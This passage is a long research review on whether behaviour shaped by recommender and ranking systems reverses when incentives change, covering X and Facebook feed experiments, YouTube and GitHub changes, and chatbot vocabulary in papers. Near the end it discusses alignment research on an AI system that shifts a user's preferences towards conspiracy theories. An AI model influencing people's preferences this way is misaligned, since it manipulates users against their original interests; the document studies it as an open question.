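Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. They compared the first 100 posts each participant would see in each feed. Political activists wrote 27 per cent of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 22 per cent in the chronological one, while news organizations wrote 11 and 27 per cent respectively. The algorithmic feed also had slightly more conservative posts. People who moved to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed unless they unfollowed them. The researchers found that if these people had switched back, the share of posts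 from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points, or 60 per cent, higher than for people who had never left. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept following much the same accounts.

If this explanation is right, people's views may have lasted because the same accounts kept supplying the same kind of posts, which is more like leftover data in a recommender than a habit. The explanation fits experiments in which people left a platform altogether and so lost both the accounts and the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarized. In another, before the 2020 US election, deactivating Facebook reduced people's reported net votes for Trump, although the effect missed the researchers' preset threshold.

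The main weakness of the X experiment is that people had chosen their initial feeds. Those on the chronological feed had made the effort to select it. More of them had a college education (63 per cent against 56), and they were slightly older and used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They could not do the same for traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish to control one's own feed. Perhaps X's algorithm sways only people who normally avoid it. In that case, people who started on the algorithmic feed would have had no shift to reverse, and their unchanged views would not be evidence that the algorithm's effects persist.

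A cleaner test would start with people who use the chronological feed, give them all the algorithm for seven weeks, and then return a random half to the chronological feed. It could also run longer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the researcher Celia Díaz Catalán pointed out that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades in the long term.

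### What a null result can mean

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that had seemed to suggest that feed ranking has no political effect. During the 2020 US election campaign, the researchers gave a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

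To see why this result is ambiguous, suppose that an algorithm has already moved someone's attitude by an amount e, and that a fraction k of the shift survives when the algorithm goes. An experiment that switches the algorithm off then measures

change = −(1 − k) × e

The change is zero if the algorithm never had an effect (e = 0) or if it had a large effect and all of it survived (k = 1). Everyone in the Facebook and Instagram experiment started with a ranked feed, so the researchers had no estimate of e and could not tell these two cases apart.

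The X experiment gives an estimate of e, about 0.12, for people who started on the chronological feed. If the algorithm had once moved its regular users by the same amount, the confidence interval for switching it off implies that no more than about a quarter of that shift disappeared within seven weeks. That assumption is the main source of uncertainty, because the regular users are different people from those who started on the chronological feed.

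The null result on Facebook and Instagram could have explanations other than persistence. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists several that the researchers offered. Three months may have been too short. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so the algorithm could influence what those friends saw and then passed on. The chronological feed also changed several things at once. On Facebook, it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half, and these changes could have pushed people's attitudes in opposite directions.

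A recommender can change faster than a list of followed accounts. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) programmed bots to replay the viewing histories of real YouTube users who watched a lot of far-right news, then switch to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations essentially vanished from the sidebar within 30 videos, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos before the switch. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots with the longer history. But the bots were programmed to switch, and a person would have to want different videos before the recommendations could adjust. Someone on a chronological feed would also have to unfollow the old accounts one by one.

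Both experiments on people studied them as audiences, while producers kept posting for ranked feeds. In the X experiment, 27 per cent of participants posted at least once a day, so they were also producers in a small way. Gauthier and colleagues reported which accounts participants followed but did not report how they wrote.

### Facebook turns away from clicks

When a platform changes its objective for everyone, producers do have a reason to respond. The best-known publisher hurt by such a change is Upworthy, whose long, teasing headlines filled Facebook feeds in 2013. Nickl and colleagues recount that Facebook's algorithm at the time favoured posts that got many clicks. Facebook then began to prioritise other responses, such as likes, shares, comments and reading time. Upworthy's posts became less visible, and its business faltered.

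Upworthy's fall in reach could happen without any of its writers changing a word. It therefore does not by itself show how quickly a style can die once the reward for it ends, though it is often used as an example of this. Suppose that two of ten publishers write teasing headlines and eight write plain ones, and that Facebook shows people equal numbers of headlines from each group. If Facebook then cuts the two publishers' reach until they supply only a tenth of what people see, teasing headlines fall from half of the feed to a tenth, even though all ten publishers are still writing as they did before.

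Headlines at other news outlets kept moving towards the style Upworthy made famous over the two decades in which Upworthy rose and fell, so the style could outlive the site's success. Nickl and colleagues point out that inviting clicks may still be useful to a publisher after Facebook stops treating clicks as the most important measure. On a newspaper's own homepage, for instance, readers still use headlines to decide what to open. The continued use of the style therefore does not mean that editors had internalized Facebook's old objective.

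The timing is also too imprecise to show how much of Upworthy's decline Facebook caused, since readers may have tired of a style that many publishers had copied. Nobody seems to have compared the headlines Upworthy's writers drafted before and after Facebook's change, although the company's archive covers part of the period.

### The 2018 change and political parties

Facebook changed its objective again in 2018 to reward comments and reshares. Hron and colleagues rely on journalism from 2021 for the reactions to this change at BuzzFeed and in Polish politics.

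Those reactions are evidence that producers can learn new behaviour under a new objective, but much weaker evidence about whether they lose the old behaviour. A party that posts more attacks because attacks get comments is responding to the current reward, and its older, more positive style may simply no longer be rewarded. To learn whether the attacks were a lasting habit, researchers would need to follow the same parties through a later change that made attacks less rewarding.

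Facebook's 2020 cut to the weight of reshares might have been such a change, but comments kept their high weight, so attacks that started arguments could still rank highly. Nobody appears to have published a count of how the Polish parties' posts changed afterwards. A count would also have to allow for elections, since parties may attack each other more during a campaign whatever the algorithm rewards.

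According to a 2022 paper cited in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), Facebook's algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties in the United States. This means that more people saw or responded to the parties' posts, which could have happened even if the parties hadn't changed what they wrote. To find out whether the parties learned to post differently, researchers have to examine the posts themselves, including those that reached almost nobody.

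### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

YouTube's move towards watch time in 2012 had a more specific target, because it followed complaints about the Reply Girls and their revealing thumbnails. The change should have hurt these creators.

| Video | Clicks | Average viewing time | Total watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with a misleading thumbnail | 100,000 | 20 seconds | 556 hours |
| Guide to repairing a bicycle | 20,000 | 4 minutes | 1,333 hours |

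The misleading video scores five times as high as the guide when videos are ranked by clicks, but the guide scores more than twice as high when they are ranked by watch time. A creator who relied on clicks from viewers who left within seconds would lose most of their reward after a switch to watch time.

The new objective still rewarded eye-catching thumbnails when the people who clicked kept watching. If a brighter picture doubles the bicycle guide's clicks and the new viewers stay just as long, its watch time also doubles. Thumbnails of astonished faces became widespread on YouTube after 2012, under an objective that was supposed to discourage empty clicks. Creators kept designing thumbnails to attract clicks, but the new system gave them a reason to, so they need not have been acting out of habit.

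It would be more informative to know how soon, if at all, the Reply Girls changed their thumbnails once the reward shrank. No systematic record of this seems to exist, and a count of surviving channels would miss anyone who gave up.

### Canada without news on Facebook

Meta removed the incentive to write for its ranking more completely for Canadian news publishers. Since August 2023, it has blocked news in Canada on its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, in response to a law that would have required it to pay publishers. A Canadian newspaper's choice of headline no longer affects its reach on Facebook, because Canadians cannot see its posts there.

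The block could be one of the best available tests of what editors have internalized. It reached every Canadian publisher at about the same time, and they did not choose it. Outlets in other English-speaking countries kept their access and could serve as a comparison. But no published study appears to have measured whether Canadian headlines changed.

Such a study could start with the 20-country collection that Nickl and colleagues used, which grows every day. The collection has many articles from some outlets one year and none the next, so an apparent change in Canadian style could come from a change in which newspapers it includes. Nickl and colleagues dealt with this by repeating their analysis on outlets that had contributed at least 500 headlines every year since 2010. The collection also finds its articles through Google News, so another company has already filtered its headlines. Complete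 records from the publishers would be better.

Researchers could then compare outlets that had relied heavily on Facebook for readers with outlets that had not. Suppose the share of headlines containing a teasing "this" or "why" fell from 30 per cent before the block to 22 per cent two years later in the first group, but stayed at 20 per cent in the second. That would suggest that Facebook had been sustaining part of the style. If neither share changed, editors might have internalized the style, but they might also be writing for search engines, newsletters and their own homepages, all of which can reward the same headlines. Interviews could help separate these explanations, as could print headlines, which readers cannot click.

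### GitHub removes its streak counters

The records are much better for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Until 19 May 2016, each programmer's profile showed how many days in a row they had contributed and their longest streak. GitHub then removed both counters without warning. The counters had given people a number to raise, and working every day is a poor proxy for writing good software. They are only an analogy for a ranking system, though, because they didn't rank anyone's work.

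Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, reconstructed the daily activity of 433,138 developers from public data. The share of developers with a streak of more than 20 days had one of its largest drops in three years just after the streak counters were removed. Holidays and server failures also broke many streaks, but people soon started new ones and the share recovered. After the counters were removed, the share kept declining over the long run. The table compares activity before and after the removal.

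| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 14-day streaks that went on to pass 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Average length of streaks that passed 14 days | 26 days | 22 days |
| Days with only one contribution, in streaks of 60 days or more | 36% | 32% |
| Share of contributions made at weekends, among developers with a 20-day streak | 24.3% | 24.0% |

The first two rows compare streaks that began in the first ten weeks of 2016 with those that began in the same weeks of 2017. The other two compare the year before the removal with the year after it.

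Days with only one contribution are the clearest sign of people contributing just to maintain their streak count, because someone who wants to keep a streak going on a busy day can make one trivial change to their code and stop. After the counter was removed, both these days and long streaks became less common, so people evidently dropped part of the behaviour.

Not all developers changed their behavior when GitHub removed its streak counters. Those with streaks of more than 200 days showed no immediate change. Chinese developers continued at about their previous level, perhaps because many of them worked such long hours that they would have contributed every day anyway. Moldon and colleagues also studied more than 1,600 people who had joined a public challenge to write code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up as soon as the counters were removed, but others continued to their hundredth day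 and stopped within the next five. The challenge had given them a goal of their own and a journal to record it in, so they didn't need GitHub's counters.

GitHub removed its streak counter but kept a calendar on each profile with a coloured square for every day of activity, so employers and friends could still see a long streak. This makes the persistence harder to interpret. Developers who kept their streaks going may have done so out of habit, but they may equally have wanted to protect a record that other people could see.

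Moldon and colleagues could not measure how much of the behaviour reverted, because they had no comparable data from before GitHub introduced the counters. If 1 per cent of 14-day streaks would normally pass 100 days without counters, the fall from 4.4 to 2.0 per cent would have undone about 70 per cent of the counters' effect. If the normal figure were 2 per cent, the reversal would be complete. The 2017 figure also comes from the same people a year later, some of whom would have lost interest in daily coding whatever GitHub did. The sudden drop in May 2016 is better evidence that the removal mattered than the comparison between years.

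The counters may also have spread streaks from one developer to another. Before the removal, developers who had kept up long streaks tended to be connected to each other on GitHub. A year later, this clustering was weaker for streaks of 15 and 32 days, but no weaker for streaks of eight days. The two measurements are not quite comparable, because the earlier one counted any streak a developer had ever achieved and the later one counted only streaks from the past year. Still, developers could no longer see their friends' totals at a glance, and any who had kept up a streak partly to match their friends would have found it easier to stop.

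These developers could see that the counters were gone when they opened their profiles, whereas a creator avoiding a penalty would see no such sign if it secretly ended. The GitHub case therefore fits the prediction that people unlearn rewarded behaviour faster than avoidance, but it does not test it, because nobody measured an avoided behaviour alongside the streaks.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

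Scientists changed their vocabulary even faster than GitHub's developers changed their routines. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, words it often uses, such as "delve" and "intricate", became much more common in scientific abstracts. Researchers published lists of these words in March and April 2024. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) analysed about 1.3 million abstracts posted on arXiv between 2018 and 2024 and found that use of the listed words began to fall in April 2024, almost as soon as the lists appeared.

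Other signs of ChatGPT's influence did not decline. "Significant" and "additionally" kept becoming more common. *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024) found that the use of "is" and "are", which ChatGPT tends to avoid, fell by more than 10 per cent in 2023. Their use continued to fall afterwards. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were still using chatbots but removing the words with a bad reputation. "Significant" is too ordinary to raise the suspicion that "delve" might.

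ChatGPT was still available and could still suggest "delve", so this was not a removal in the usual sense, but publicity had attached a penalty to the word. Authors also had very little to unlearn. Someone who accepts a chatbot's wording may never have picked up "delve" as a habit, just as an editor can publish a teasing headline selected by a test without learning to write one. Geng and Trotta found that telling a model to avoid four such words made them less frequent in its revisions but didn't eliminate them.

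The chatbots also changed. Another research team had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began before that release. That is a good argument about the first month or so, but newer models could have caused much of the later decline. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had several models rewrite the same summaries and found that newer ones had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate".

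Their other examples suggest that scientific prose follows whichever models people currently use. "Together" became rarer and then rebounded, probably because older and newer models differ in how often they use it. "Via" and "beyond" became more common in titles from 2025, and newer models use both often. If authors had internalized an older model's vocabulary, it should have lingered in their writing after they changed models. But the counts combine text from chatbot users and non-users, so they can't show which words any one author kept. Comparing scientists' summaries with their handwritten notes or unscripted talks would be better evidence.

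In a broader count, *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) also found that words now come and go unusually fast. They took computer science summaries from 2013 to 2025 and identified the 100 words whose frequency changed most in each overlapping three-year period. Many more style words rose and then fell between 2022 and 2025 than in any earlier period, while words for research topics showed no such jump. The researchers say that authors may have been avoiding suspicion or using newer models, and that their data do not separate the two explanations.

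They also explain mathematically why the decline of a telltale word need not mean that people rely less on chatbots. In their model, a writer chooses how much of the work to give a chatbot and how much to edit the result. The writer's payoff is

quality − penalty for looking like a chatbot − effort of writing − effort of editing

In the following invented case, the penalty is so large that nobody risks it. The writer's own prose also contains a few of the suspicious words, so they must edit whichever draft they use.

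| | Writer's own draft | Chatbot's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the arguments | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Loss of quality from suspicious words | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Effort of writing | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Payoff if nobody checks** | **3.5** | **3.0** |
| Effort of removing the suspicious words | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| **Payoff if the words must go** | **2.5** | **2.8** |

When nobody checks for suspicious words, the writer prefers their own draft. Checking means the writer must edit those words out of both drafts, and this editing also fixes the main fault in the chatbot's draft. The writer then prefers the chatbot's draft for its arguments. The final text no longer contains the suspicious words, but the writer relies more on the chatbot than before. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this can happen however severe the penalty is, but only under certain conditions. For example, checking would never increase chatbot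 use if editing could not hide the chatbot's involvement.

The same could happen when a platform penalizes a visible trick. If Facebook demoted headlines containing "you won't believe", publishers might drop the phrase and tease readers with different wording. A researcher who counted only the phrase would record a quick and complete reversal, even though publishers were still teasing readers.

### The cases compared

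The table lists each change and what people stopped doing afterwards. "No count" means there appears to be no published measurement of the behaviour before and after the change.

| What changed | People affected | How long researchers followed them | What reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's ranked feed, switched off for some users in 2023 | 3,759 regular users of the ranked feed, about half of whom switched | 7 weeks | Neither political attitudes nor followed accounts changed significantly |
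| Facebook's and Instagram's ranked feeds, switched off for some users in 2020 | Consenting US users | 3 months | Time on the platforms fell, but political attitudes did not change significantly |
| Facebook's preference for clicks, after 2013 | Upworthy and other publishers | No count of drafts | Upworthy lost reach, while similar headlines kept spreading elsewhere |
| Facebook's objective, replaced in 2018 | Publishers and political parties | No count | Unknown; some producers moved towards the new objective |
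| YouTube's emphasis on clicks, reduced in 2012 | Creators, including the Reply Girls | No count | Unknown; eye-catching thumbnails continued to pay |
| News on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, blocked since 2023 | Canadian publishers | No count of headlines | Unknown |
| GitHub's streak counters, removed in 2016 | 433,138 developers | About a year | The share of 14-day streaks passing 100 days more than halved, but some groups carried on |
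| The reputation of "delve" and similar words, damaged in 2024 | Authors of scientific papers | About 9 months in the main study | The publicized words declined, while less noticeable signs of chatbot use kept growing |

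## What can reverse taught behaviour

GitHub removed its streak counters and left programmers to decide whether to continue their streaks. A platform that wants people to unlearn a behaviour can do more, but what would help depends on why the behaviour has lasted.

| What keeps the behaviour going | What could change it | What probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| An untested belief that a word is unsafe | A safe way to try the word | Ending the penalty quietly |
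| A habit that a familiar cue sets off | A different cue, or a reward for doing something else | An explanation that the habit no longer pays |
| Caring about a number | Hiding the number | A better number |
| Everyone expecting everyone else to do it | An agreed date for switching, or a temporary penalty | Persuading people one at a time |
| Followed accounts and stored viewing data | Unfollowing, resetting or retraining | A chronological feed on its own |

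Researchers have tested only a few of these remedies, mostly on people who read and share posts rather than people who make them for a living.

### New rewards

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, tested whether different rewards would teach people to share different news. They showed 601 people 80 headlines that looked like Facebook posts. One group won points for sharing true headlines and passing over false ones, a second won points for the opposite, and a third got no points. Everyone then decided whether to share 16 new headlines as they normally would, with no points on offer. The researchers left out 120 people who had not realized the points had stopped, though including them gave the same results.

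| Group | True headlines shared in training | False headlines shared in training | True headlines shared afterwards | False headlines shared afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No points | 45% | 19% | 40% | 24% |
| Points for accuracy | 72% | 26% | 66% | 24% |
| Points for misinformation | 48% | 43% | 54% | 33% |

After the points stopped, the accuracy group still shared far more true headlines than the group that had never had points, but just as many false ones, so the training had not made people warier of false news. People who had won points for misinformation quickly went back to favouring true headlines. They shared true headlines at a rate 21 percentage points higher than false ones, compared with a gap of 16 in the group without points, although they shared more of both kinds than that group did.

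All three groups said that sharing truthful information was very important to them, averaging between 6.4 and 6.7 out of 7. The accuracy training may have lasted better because it pushed people towards something they already wanted. Ceylan and colleagues attribute the persistence to habit, since the training changed what people shared without changing their stated goals. But the points also showed people which headlines were true, so they may have become better at recognizing true ones, or guessed that the researchers approved of accuracy. The 16 headlines came straight after the training, with no later follow-up. A test of reversal would also need people to go through one kind of training and then the other, and nobody did.

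Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, a 2025 review of the paper, found serious problems in another of its studies but fewer and smaller ones in this experiment. One concerns the claim that the training worked about equally well on people with weak and strong sharing habits. Ceylan and colleagues infer this from the absence of a significant difference in a statistical model that failed to converge, so it is unclear how well new rewards work on people with the strongest habits. The researchers dispute how serious the review's criticisms are.

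Ceylan and colleagues also suggest changing the cues, by adding buttons such as "fact-check" or "skip" or by removing one-click sharing. Earlier research had found that updates to Facebook's design disrupted habitual posting. A creator who always ends with "What do you think?" could likewise try changing the script template.

If people keep a style because others do, a temporary penalty could be enough to end it. In the earlier model of creators who gain by matching each other, a penalty above 0.8 makes creators leave the optimized style. Without a penalty, the style can survive only while more than 60 per cent of creators use it. If a tenth of the remaining users leave each month, 66 per cent of creators still use it after four months and 59 per cent after five. If the platform ends the penalty after four months, creators drift back, and 90 per cent use the style a year later. If the platform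 ends it after five months, creators keep leaving, and 17 per cent use the style a year later.

Fear of penalties produced "unalive", and new penalties might lead creators to avoid things that the platform never meant to discourage. A newsroom can change its style guide on an agreed day without penalties, but millions of creators cannot easily coordinate like that. If creators wrongly think that others like the style, publishing the results of an anonymous poll might help.

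### Ranking against the old lesson

A platform can also use ranking to push people the other way. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X without the company's help, using a browser extension to reorder feeds in an experiment with 1,256 Americans. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days with no changes, the extension spent seven days moving flagged posts down the feed for some people and inserting extra ones for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. The researchers didn't delete any posts, as team member Chenyan Jia stressed to Northeastern Global News.

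In a survey the day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale of 0 to 100. People who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The 2.1-degree estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Moving hostile posts down also made people less angry and sad while they were using the feed, but the survey afterwards found no significant difference in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the warmer feelings lasted.

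Switching off X's algorithm did not change people's dislike of the other party, perhaps because a chronological feed still shows hostile posts from the accounts they follow. Piccardi's extension targeted those posts directly, but it is less clear that it reversed anything. The researchers compared people whose feeds it changed with people who still had X's usual feed, so the 2-degree difference in feelings toward the other party could mean that the extension undid hostility X had caused, or that it changed feelings X had not affected.

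Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer experiment around the 2024 US election. For six months, they gave 9,386 desktop users either normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 outlets. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own. An overall index of polarization fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. Users given the alternatives spent about 20 seconds a day more on X and 20 seconds less on Facebook, and reported slightly worse experiences.

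The last survey was in January 2025 and the new rankings ran until February, so this experiment doesn't show whether their effects would last after they ended either. Stray and colleagues call the effect sustainable because a platform could keep such a ranking in place indefinitely. That may be true, but people would then be influenced by a different ranking algorithm rather than free of the old one's effects.

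Short experiments can miss effects that build slowly. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from technology companies, ranking changes on social media can affect daily use with a half-life of about a month, meaning that half of the eventual effect appears in that time. If feelings changed at the same pace, a seven-day experiment would catch about 15 per cent of the eventual effect and a six-month one about 98 per cent. Yet the six-month experiment did not find a larger effect than the seven-day one. The comparison is rough, because the six-month experiment used different rankings and could not change what people saw on their phones, but it gives no sign that the effect keeps growing.

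Neither experiment gave creators much reason to change, because altering a few thousand feeds hardly affects anyone's reach. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, partly because journalists, politicians and other creators would adapt to it. They also collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote. Researchers could use these to check whether people who see calmer posts for months begin to write more calmly. Collecting more posts and comments after the rankings ended could show whether they continue.

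### Clearing what the system left behind

Gauthier and colleagues found that people who had followed new accounts under X's algorithm kept following them after it was switched off. If accounts followed this way sustain people's views, leaving a platform entirely should change those views more than a new feed does. Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, tested the effect of leaving on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27 per cent of these users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day, and the rest to deactivate for one week.

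The longer break reduced political participation, mainly online, but *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* reports effects close to zero on polarization, turnout and opinions of the candidates. Leaving Facebook seems to have reduced people's knowledge of general news, and may have made them less likely to believe misinformation. Experiments that changed only the feed also found no significant effect on polarization, whether they made it chronological, as described earlier, or removed political adverts for six weeks (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*).

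So leaving a platform does not reliably reverse polarization. People who left Facebook in the 2018 experiment did become less polarized, but that experiment was not in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when people hear about politics everywhere. As with the chronological feeds, a result near zero could also mean that the platforms had never polarized these people much. Deactivation also only hides an account, so someone who reactivates it still has the same friends and followed pages. A better test would have some people unfollow every account they had added under the ranked feed and compare them with others who only switched to a chronological one.

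Clearing a recommender's data is harder. Someone can delete their viewing history, but the system will then rely more on records of similar people, which the old ranking rule also shaped. Luo and colleagues describe how a recommender can get stuck in an "inaction zone", where it has too little evidence about a person's tastes to change what it shows them. Similarly, a creator who never tries the word "kill" has too little evidence about how the system treats it to change their own behaviour.

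A platform can get such a system unstuck by temporarily showing people more of what it has neglected. After years of boosting teasing headlines, for example, it could boost plain ones for a while to collect evidence about who likes them. Luo and colleagues think well-designed interventions like this could improve recommendations. But the campaign they studied encouraged people to go to bed and instead kept them up later, so a platform would need to keep measuring the effects after the boost ended.

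Users can also give the algorithm evidence it lacks. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom said they had interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw. The paper also models a recommender that learns too little about a minority's tastes and shows its members popular items instead. If enough people in the majority deliberately engage with a neglected item, the system starts recommending it to those who would like it. The campaign must be strong enough for the system to detect, but not so strong that the system treats the campaigners as members of the minority.

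Fedorova and colleagues got similar results with data from the book site Goodreads, but they simulated a campaign by 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers. Few real campaigns could recruit so many. In their model, a successful campaign also benefits a platform that wants engagement, so platforms may have little reason to prevent one.

### Believing an announcement or testing a fear

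Telling people that a penalty has ended should be the cheapest remedy, but it can fail even with reasonable people. Suppose again that "kill" is worth 1.0 to a creator if there is no penalty and 0.4 if there is one, while "unalive" is always worth 0.9. Let q be the creator's confidence that there is no penalty. "Kill" is the better choice only if

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 0.4 > 0.9

which means that q must be above 83 per cent. A creator who thinks the platform is probably telling the truth, but is only 70 per cent sure, should keep writing "unalive".

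Now suppose that the creator is initially 50 per cent confident that there is no penalty, and the platform denies having one. A platform without a penalty would certainly deny having one, and a platform with a secret penalty would do so with probability r. The denial should raise the creator's confidence to 1/(1 + r), which is above the 83 per cent needed for the denial to work only if r is below 0.2. Creators who distrusted Douyin's denials evidently thought r was higher. A platform could make its denial more credible by giving outside auditors access to its systems, or by promising to compensate creators for lost views if the denial proved false.

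Testing the word may persuade people more effectively, because they can see the result for themselves. YouTube's thumbnail tests convinced MrBeast to drop a style he had used for years. A similar tool could caption the same video with "kill" for some viewers and "unalive" for others, then compare how widely the platform recommended each version. Without such a tool, the test is slow. If a creator's views typically vary by half their average from one video to the next, detecting a 60 per cent penalty would take about 11 videos with each word, at the error rates used earlier for headlines. Creators who fear lasting harm to their account won't start the test, so the platform would have to promise that a failed test had no further consequences. Creators who distrust the platform might also distrust its tool, so a test that outside researchers ran across many accounts could be more convincing.

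Information can also remind people of what they already want. In another study, Ceylan and colleagues asked 839 people to judge headlines for accuracy and to say which they would share. Those who judged accuracy first shared 9 per cent of the false headlines, while those who chose what to share first shared 13 per cent. The researchers conclude that judging accuracy first did not help the most habitual sharers. Transparent Replications object that the study never tested this directly, and that its graph shows strongly habitual people sharing fewer false headlines when they judged accuracy first, 22 per cent rather than 30. But they don't consider the graph reliable, so it is still unclear whether a reminder helps people with strong habits.

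The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess things like someone's interests. That version doesn't have to be chronological or the default. A feed ranked by total clicks nationwide could qualify, although it would reward the same headlines as before.

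Switching to a chronological feed does not restore a person's earlier habits. They still follow the same accounts and avoid the words they learned to avoid, and creators have the same incentives as long as most of their audience stays with the ranked feed. The right to opt out is worthwhile because it lets people choose how their feed is ordered from then on, but the law does not require platforms to help them unlearn old habits.

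### Whose preferences to restore

Reversing taught behaviour requires a baseline to return to, and it is not obvious which one to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but becomes a believer and wants more if an AI system shows him some. The system should never show them according to his original preferences, but always should according to his new ones. The same mathematics can also describe changes that most people would welcome, so it is not enough to decide which of Bob's preferences should count.

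Carroll and colleagues measure influence against the way a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Nobody knows that baseline for someone who has made videos for ten years, because their tastes would have changed anyway through age, friends and other media. In their example, Bob goes back to his old preferences whenever the system does nothing, but real people may not.

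Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences can change, and find faults in all of them. For example, a writer who used to dislike teasing headlines might enjoy writing them after years under a ranking algorithm. A system that served the writer's original preferences would push them back towards plain headlines, but it would also resist changes of mind that the writer had good reasons for. A system that served their current preferences would leave them alone, but under that rule any system could justify its influence by making people like the result.

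The most cautious definition allows a system to act only if the person would prefer the outcome to inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have. This rule would have prevented the ranking system from changing the writer's taste, but it now also prevents anyone from changing that taste back if it would not fade by itself.

There is a good case for leaving the writer alone. People also get their tastes from parents, teachers and newspapers that wanted to sell copies, and we don't usually say that those tastes belong to someone else. Deliberate reversal also needs a target and a measure of success, so it too optimizes for a proxy. Stray and colleagues reduced their measure of polarization but made people's reported experiences slightly worse. People may not notice the reversal, either. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74 per cent of participants said that the extension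 had not affected their experience of X. They had agreed to be studied, but a platform could make the same change for everyone without asking.

On the other hand, a platform that ranks posts is already influencing people, and it has to put the posts in some order. If it taught people to be hostile to sell more advertising, leaving that hostility alone protects the result of a choice those people never made. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it or enforce agreement, and some people would accept that aim whatever their politics. Asking people for consent helps, but the system has already changed the people who answer. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, who might ask for more conspiracy theories.

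The objection is weaker when the behaviour is part of a job. A newspaper is responsible for what it publishes, so it can tell its staff to stop writing teasing headlines without claiming authority over what they enjoy. Changing how millions of people feel about a political party needs a much stronger justification. Testing whether creators can safely use a word they fear needs very little justification, because it leaves the choice to them. Some who learn that "kill" is safe will go back to it, and others will keep using "unalive" because they now prefer it.
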